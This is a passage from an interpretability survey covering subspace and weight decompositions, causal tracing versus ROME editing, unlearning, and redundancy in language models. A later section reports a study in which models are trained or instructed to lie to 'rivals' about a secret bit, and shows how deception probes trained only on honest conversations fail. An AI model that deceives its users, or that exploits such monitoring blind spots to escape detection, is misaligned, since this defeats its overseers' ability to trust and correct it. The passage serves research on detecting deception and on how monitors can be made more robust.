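Another option is to divide the whole activation space before forming any hypothesis, as Huang and Hahn (2025) do in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Their starting point is that mutually exclusive features can share a subspace with little interference, because only one is active at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "under" and "over". Features that often occur together, such as a word and its topic, should occupy separate subspaces.

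The method rotates the activation vectors and divides the coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance between each vector and its nearest neighbour within each block. If a block contains only mutually exclusive features, its points are concentrated along a few lines, so each point has close neighbours. Mixing two unrelated groups of features in one block spreads the points out. During training, the method also estimates the mutual information between blocks and merges any two for which it is too high.

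Huang and Hahn tested the resulting subspaces on five pieces of information from known circuits in GPT-2 small, such as the position of the repeated name in the IOI task. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effects were distributed. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all the effect. It averaged 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping SAE features, and 0.21 for a random rotation.

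In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the method separated two ways of answering a question. Each prompt made a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false answer about 60 per cent of the time. This rose to 100 per cent when the researchers patched a 256-dimensional subspace of the model's 1,536 dimensions with values from prompts about an invented person, apparently because the patch disabled the model's own knowledge of Planck. When only the person in the opening false statement was invented, patching this subspace had almost no effect, and a different, 64-dimensional subspace mattered instead.

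Two copies of the same property share a lot of information, so the method should tend to merge them into one block. A researcher can then change both copies together, but can't tell from the block how many copies it contains. Huang and Hahn patched the subspaces at every token position at once in Qwen, so their experiment couldn't detect copies at different positions.

Both DAS and this partition work at one layer. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched across layers for a few neurons that could start a task, such as translating a word into French, without any examples in the prompt. They considered the outputs of all attention heads at the last token. For each neuron, they measured how much its average value differed between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none, and estimated how this difference would affect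 the model's prediction of the right answer. They started with the most promising neurons, then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to use and how much to add to each.

Changing 64 neurons gave average accuracies of 86 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and type of task, compared with 1 to 28 per cent without any change. Changing the neurons initially chosen, all with the same strength, gave only 53 to 74 per cent. Changing some neurons with a large predicted benefit lowered the right answer's score, and the best strength for one neuron depended on another's. Scoring neurons separately would miss these interactions.

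Small sets of neurons worked much better when they came from several layers rather than one, but with 64 or more neurons, a single layer could be enough. This suggests that different sets of neurons can start the same task, although they might all rely on the same components in later layers. Ernst and colleagues' experiments show that the selected neurons are sufficient to start a task. Removing them while the model follows ordinary examples would test whether they are also necessary. As in the toy network above, adding values could start a task through a route the model doesn't normally use.

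### Splitting the weights

An activation vector shows what a network represents at one point, but the weights determine what happens next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide the weights. Their method expresses each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads the activation vector along V and writes its result along U. For example, one might detect that the subject is plural and write a signal that favors a plural verb. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate operations on features in superposition.

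A trained network uses only some of its subcomponents on any given input. The method trains a second network to estimate a causal importance value g for every subcomponent at every token. If g is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent shouldn't affect the output, while a subcomponent with a g of 1 must stay intact. To test these values, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and compares the new output with the original.

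Five terms in the training objective shape the result:

- **Random removal:** the output should stay the same for randomly chosen values of m.
- **Adversarial removal:** the output should stay the same even for values of m that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible.
- **Few parts per input:** the importance values should be as low as possible, through a penalty on the sum of gᵖ, where p is a positive number.
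- **Rarely used parts:** an extra penalty applies to subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which encourages the method to split up those that do several jobs.
- **Small remainder:** the subcomponents should account for nearly all of the original weights.

The first two terms express the main requirement, that every subset of subcomponents containing the important ones should reproduce the output. There are too many subsets to test them all, so the method samples them in these two ways.

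### Parts that cancel, and parts that duplicate one another

Removing all the unimportant parts together is a weaker test than removing them in every combination. Suppose part A adds 3 points to an answer's score and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who ran only that test could call both unimportant. But removing only A lowers the score by 3, and removing only B raises it by 3, so under the stricter test both must have an importance of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues use this case to justify testing every combination.

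The rule treats duplicates differently. If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, either can be removed as long as the other is kept. The table shows what the definition implies for four simple arrangements.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Lowest importance values that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cancel | output changes | output changes | no change | both 1 |
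| A and B add up | output changes | output changes | output changes | both 1 |
| Either is enough | no change | no change | output changes | one is 1, the other 0 |
| Neither matters | no change | no change | no change | both 0 |

If a network has two interchangeable parts, A and B, the penalty on importance therefore tends to reduce the importance of one to zero, much as a greedy circuit search discards one input to an OR gate. This can change if half of A and half of B together do the work of one whole part. Giving each an importance of ½ then satisfies the rule, and the penalty is 2 × (½)ᵖ, compared with 1 for using one whole part. So the method would split the importance between A and B if p is above 1, and choose one of them if p is below 1.

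The rule could also assign high importance to the wrong part. If part A produces the output in the intact model and part B produces it only when A is removed, the output is preserved as long as either part remains. Giving B an importance of 1 and A an importance of 0 satisfies the rule just as well as the reverse, although B contributes nothing in the intact model. A high importance value shows that a part belongs to one sufficient set, but not that the model would fail without that part.

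The method can separate copies only if they read or write along different directions or belong to different matrices. Otherwise, their sum is a single subcomponent.

### Results from a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 were important at any one token, about 2 per cent of those in use.

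The original model's prediction error was 2.71 nats. It was 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place and the remainder left out, 2.84 with random removal, and 2.94 when the researchers kept only subcomponents with an importance above zero. This last change raised perplexity by about 26 per cent over the original model. The important subcomponents therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but removing the others still makes its predictions worse.

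The model was much further from meeting the requirement for every subset. When an optimiser had 20 steps to find the most damaging removal, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 25 after 160, when the output had little in common with the original. None of these removals affected a subcomponent with full importance.

Many tiny contributions could produce this pattern. Suppose 500 unimportant parts each raise a score by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing all 1,000 leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random half typically changes it by about 0.16. But removing the 500 that raise the score lowers it by 5, so an adversary can do great damage without removing any part that matters much by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such removals wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so it is unclear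 how much resistance a good decomposition should have.

In the attention layers, individual subcomponents usually spanned several heads. Heads that seem redundant because they share a function may therefore implement one operation together, in which case removing one head would remove only part of that operation. One subcomponent responds to certain forms of the verb "to be" and interacts with two others in the same layer. These two interactions seem to have mostly the same role, which makes them promising candidates for redundancy, but the overlap doesn't establish that either would be enough without the other.

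A researcher could look for duplicates that received no importance by removing a subcomponent with high importance and estimating all the importance values again, with the altered model's output as the new target. If a dormant duplicate took over, the output would hardly change, and the duplicate's importance should rise from near 0 to near 1. This would extend conditional co-ablation from attention heads to pieces of the weights, and it would have the same difficulty with three or more interchangeable parts.

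## Does knowing where information sits tell you where to change it or watch for it?

Knowing where information sits is only a rough guide to where to change it or watch for it. Tracing experiments have found the token and the broad range of layers where language models recall facts, but the results barely predict which layer is best to edit. A change in one place can also alter an answer while the original information survives elsewhere. Monitoring is easier than removal in principle, because it needs only one readable copy, while removal has to reach every copy that still matters.

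### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. It runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, record every activation vector and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model loses much of its information about the subject.
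3. In the restored run, keep the noise but set the activation vector at one layer and token to its clean value. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that vector's tracing effect.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

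They tested this with rank-one model editing, or ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP. ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that converts a key k, representing a subject, into a value Wk, representing facts about it. It first finds a new value v* that makes the model give the desired answer. It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where k* is the subject's key and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. Other subjects' values move less, depending on how similar their keys are. If C is the identity matrix, for example, a key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to k* gets a tenth of the change.

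On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, edited models gave the target answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer doesn't confirm that tracing found where the model stores the fact, because an edit at another middle layer could have worked too.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

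Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A rise from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

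At most layers, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well it could be edited there was close to zero. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, it was −0.13. If edits worked best where a model stores a fact, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit scores. Tracing effects alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8 per cent.

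A ceiling effect probably accounts for part of this. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing the true answer and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found similarly weak correlations in more models.

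Tracing is a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of left to right. Tracing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, as in ordinary language models. Edits worked best at that token and much worse at tokens after the subject. The best range of layers for editing overlapped with the traced range but didn't match it, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them.

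A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited part normally controls the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca 7B answer more truthfully by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When they added the average difference in activations between true and false answers, the heads that a probe had picked out did far better than random ones. When they instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training with no restriction on heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random and edited alone, five matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

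### Redundancy as one explanation among several

Redundancy could explain why tracing finds a fact at one layer while an edit works at another, since both layers may contribute to the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But a single-layer edit leaves the other copies supporting the old answer, so it must outweigh them to work. If five layers each add 1 point to the logit of "Seattle", an edit at a sixth layer that adds 8 points to "Paris" changes the answer without altering any of the five.

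The same mismatch between tracing and editing would arise if layers processed a fact in sequence, with no redundant copies. If one layer looks up the fact, a second refines it and a third passes it on, an edit to any of them can change the answer. Tracing also differs from editing in that it shows which activation vectors can restore an answer when the subject is missing from the rest of the run, while editing changes weights and leaves the subject intact.

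Tracing results may be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Three prompts can't show how common this is, and the model may actually use different layers for different wordings. Descriptions of the results can also mislead. *Moir* (2026) calls factual recall highly localised in Qwen3-8B and broadly distributed in OLMo2-7B. Qwen's effects were larger, but they stayed high across ten layers, while OLMo's covered only seven.

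### What an edit leaves in place

An edited model may still contain the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) examined edits such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They used ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several layers. In three models, they found a small set of positions in an edited weight matrix that edits to many unrelated facts depended on. When they set the weights at those positions to zero, the models again preferred the original answer in 68 to 82 per cent of edits that had not been used to find the positions.

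The same positions also worked for facts that weren't used in the search, so they couldn't have supplied the old answers, and those answers must have survived in the remaining weights. Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits write an unusually strong signal, which draws the attention of later layers and suppresses the original fact. This fits the idea that the edit outweighs the original fact, but it doesn't establish that the fact had several copies. ROME changes only one layer, so a single copy in any other layer would survive.

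Editing several layers together can have effects that none of the edits has alone. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines how MEMIT, as a side effect, makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. Updating five layers together reduced the study's measure of dispersion by 38 per cent, while the effects of the five updates applied separately added up to about 3 per cent. The paper concludes that a layer-by-layer analysis would have found nothing, but that is true only if the analysis applies each update alone. Removing any one of the five updates from the full set undid about half of the effect, so the layers behave more like inputs to an AND gate than like spare copies.

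Sometimes a fact needs to be in several places because the model uses it at different stages. Suppose a model is edited to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain. When asked which country has the world's tallest building, it must first identify the building and then look up where it is. An edit in an early layer won't help if the model identifies the building only in a later one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore proposes writing the same fact into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separate edits because it found that formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule depended mostly on early layers, and worked instances of the rule on middle ones.

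### Does unlearning work better in the right place?

Unlearning methods try to remove specific information, such as private data, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers rarely know where a model stores that information, so two groups planted information in weights they chose.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two language models facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random tenth of the MLPs' value vectors to change. (An MLP's output is a weighted sum of these vectors.) They then applied four unlearning methods, either to the same vectors or to an equally large random set of other vectors. They scored how well each method balanced forgetting the target facts with keeping others, and the scores for the two sets were almost the same. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.619 for the vectors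 trained on the facts and 0.625 for the other set. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Changing vectors that don't hold a learned fact can cancel the fact's effect on the output without erasing it. Suppose an MLP's output on some input is 2v₁ + 3v₂, and learning a fact adds d to v₁, which adds 2d to the output. Subtracting ⅔d from v₂ restores the original output. On another input with weights of 1 and 3, the learned change adds d and the correction subtracts 2d, so the two no longer cancel. Lee and colleagues found that training the wrong vectors could work about as well as training the right ones at bringing each layer's outputs close to those of a model that had never learned the facts. Their tests don't show whether this would hold for very different inputs.

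Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They planted personal details of six groups of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, confining the details of each group to its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They scored each unlearning method by the probability that a weight holding the target data showed more sign of the method's changes than a weight elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, barely above chance, while a method that knew the right weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well.

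Information that a method has only suppressed can return later. Email addresses returned least after unlearning in the right weights, but for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method held up equally well. The methods also differed in their training objectives, so location may not explain the whole advantage. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same, so theirs is the cleaner test of location, but they measured only how the models behaved straight after unlearning. Both studies planted the information artificially, and Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store memories so locally.

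How well an edit works also depends on what the edited part does. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished layers that look up a fact about a subject from later parts that turn it into an answer. They edited three language models to change which sport the models associate with certain athletes. When they edited parts chosen for their effect on the output, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Edits to the lookup layers left much less of this information and carried over far better from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions.

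This result limits what we can conclude from Hase and colleagues' experiment. Edits at many different sites may change one answer equally well, yet leave different amounts of the old fact for the rest of the network to use. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports a similar result: existing unlearning methods barely changed the weight vectors that encoded particular concepts, whereas directly ablating those vectors removed the associated knowledge. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats location as one piece of evidence for choosing an intervention, not as the choice itself.

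Developers could avoid the search by controlling where a model stores information during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that lets examples of unwanted knowledge update only a designated set of weights. The method also trains the model to handle other material with those weights switched off, so that developers can delete them later. Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to push it into removable experts, sub-networks that a model uses selectively. After the researchers deleted those experts from one model, it still scored 64.3 per cent on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, so they needed a further clean-up step.

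### Reading one copy, removing every copy

Suppose a network holds five copies of a fact, and a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The search will find at least one copy 99.999 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent of the time. One copy is enough to monitor for the fact, but erasing it requires finding all five. If the goal is only to change behaviour, and later layers use just two of the copies, it is enough to find those two. Removing private data requires finding the unused copies as well.

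The monitor's advantage depends on detecting the intended information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. If it detects the prescribed answer, it will get the true bit backwards when the user is a rival.

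This can happen even when the truth is easy to read. Let t be the truth and a the prescribed answer, each coded as +1 or −1, and suppose one neuron holds t and a second holds 3a. In conversations with allies, a = t, so the activation vectors are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). A probe trained to separate these by the widest margin reads along (1, 3), which gives a score of t + 9a. In conversations with rivals, a = −t, so the score is −8t and the probe is wrong every time. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation would learn to use only the first neuron.

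Jayabahu found both outcomes. The scores below are ROC-AUCs on conversations with rivals, so a score of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, trained to deceive rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, trained to deceive rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
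| Mistral 7B, gives rivals the same bit every time | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped representing the truth. Removing a direction didn't make the truth unreadable either. In a version of the game where the model answers with the bit itself, Jayabahu removed the direction that separates the two possible answers and refitted the probes trained on allies. Their scores barely changed, staying at 0.000 in Gemma and falling from 0.998 to 0.997 in Llama. The bit also remained decodable in other ablation tests.

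That matches the asymmetry between reading and removing, but it is weak evidence for spare copies, because removing any direction other than the difference between the class means can leave a single copy readable. The direction that was better for reading the truth also gave less control over answers in a Gemma model instructed to deceive. When the bit was 1, steering along the direction of the better truth probe moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 0.37 and 0.52, while steering along that of the misleading probe moved it between 0.16 and 0.93. Jayabahu notes that the same push on every trial might simply favour one answer, so this doesn't show which information the model uses.

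The most important limitation, according to Jayabahu, is that the prompt states the bit. The probe may therefore be reading a retained copy of the input, in which case a monitor could get the same information from the prompt. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But the models in that version deceived rivals only some of the time.

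The better probes also had about twice as many training examples, and they needed labelled cases of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone. The study used one game with single-token answers, and its records are too incomplete to calculate confidence intervals for the main results.

### Does multiple realisability limit mechanistic methods?

A function is multiply realisable if different arrangements of parts can perform it, as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. Some AI safety researchers argue that the functions neural networks perform are multiply realisable, and that this limits what mechanistic interpretability can do for safety. If a network can produce the same behaviour through many activation patterns or pathways, a monitor or an edit tied to one of them may miss the rest. These researchers cite the self-repair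 in Chinchilla, and expect the problem to grow as models get larger.

The evidence supports this as a warning about methods that examine one part at a time, but less convincingly as a general limit. Part of Chinchilla's self-repair came from late layers opposing the answer less, which isn't a second way of producing it. The experiments by Wang and Veitch and by Lee and colleagues show that training can create the same change at many sites, but not that the original model already had a working mechanism at each one. A search of the original model's weights might find an alternative mechanism that already exists, but not one that only further training would create.

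The reply to the argument is that a function spread over several parts is still located in that set of parts, which joint and conditional interventions can find. The best evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked most of the known backup heads near the top once the researchers specified which heads to remove first. Some larger models have also lost an ability completely when researchers removed a small set of heads or connections, which would be unlikely if other parts could always take over.

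Searching for combinations of parts has been shown to work mainly where researchers already knew much of the circuit, and the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that redundancy makes computation impossible to locate, but it doesn't guarantee that a search has found every part. Missing a copy matters more for removal than for monitoring, because the information can survive in that copy after erasure, while a monitor can still read another. Further training can also create new pathways, so a developer who updates a model would have to repeat the search and retest any monitor based on it.
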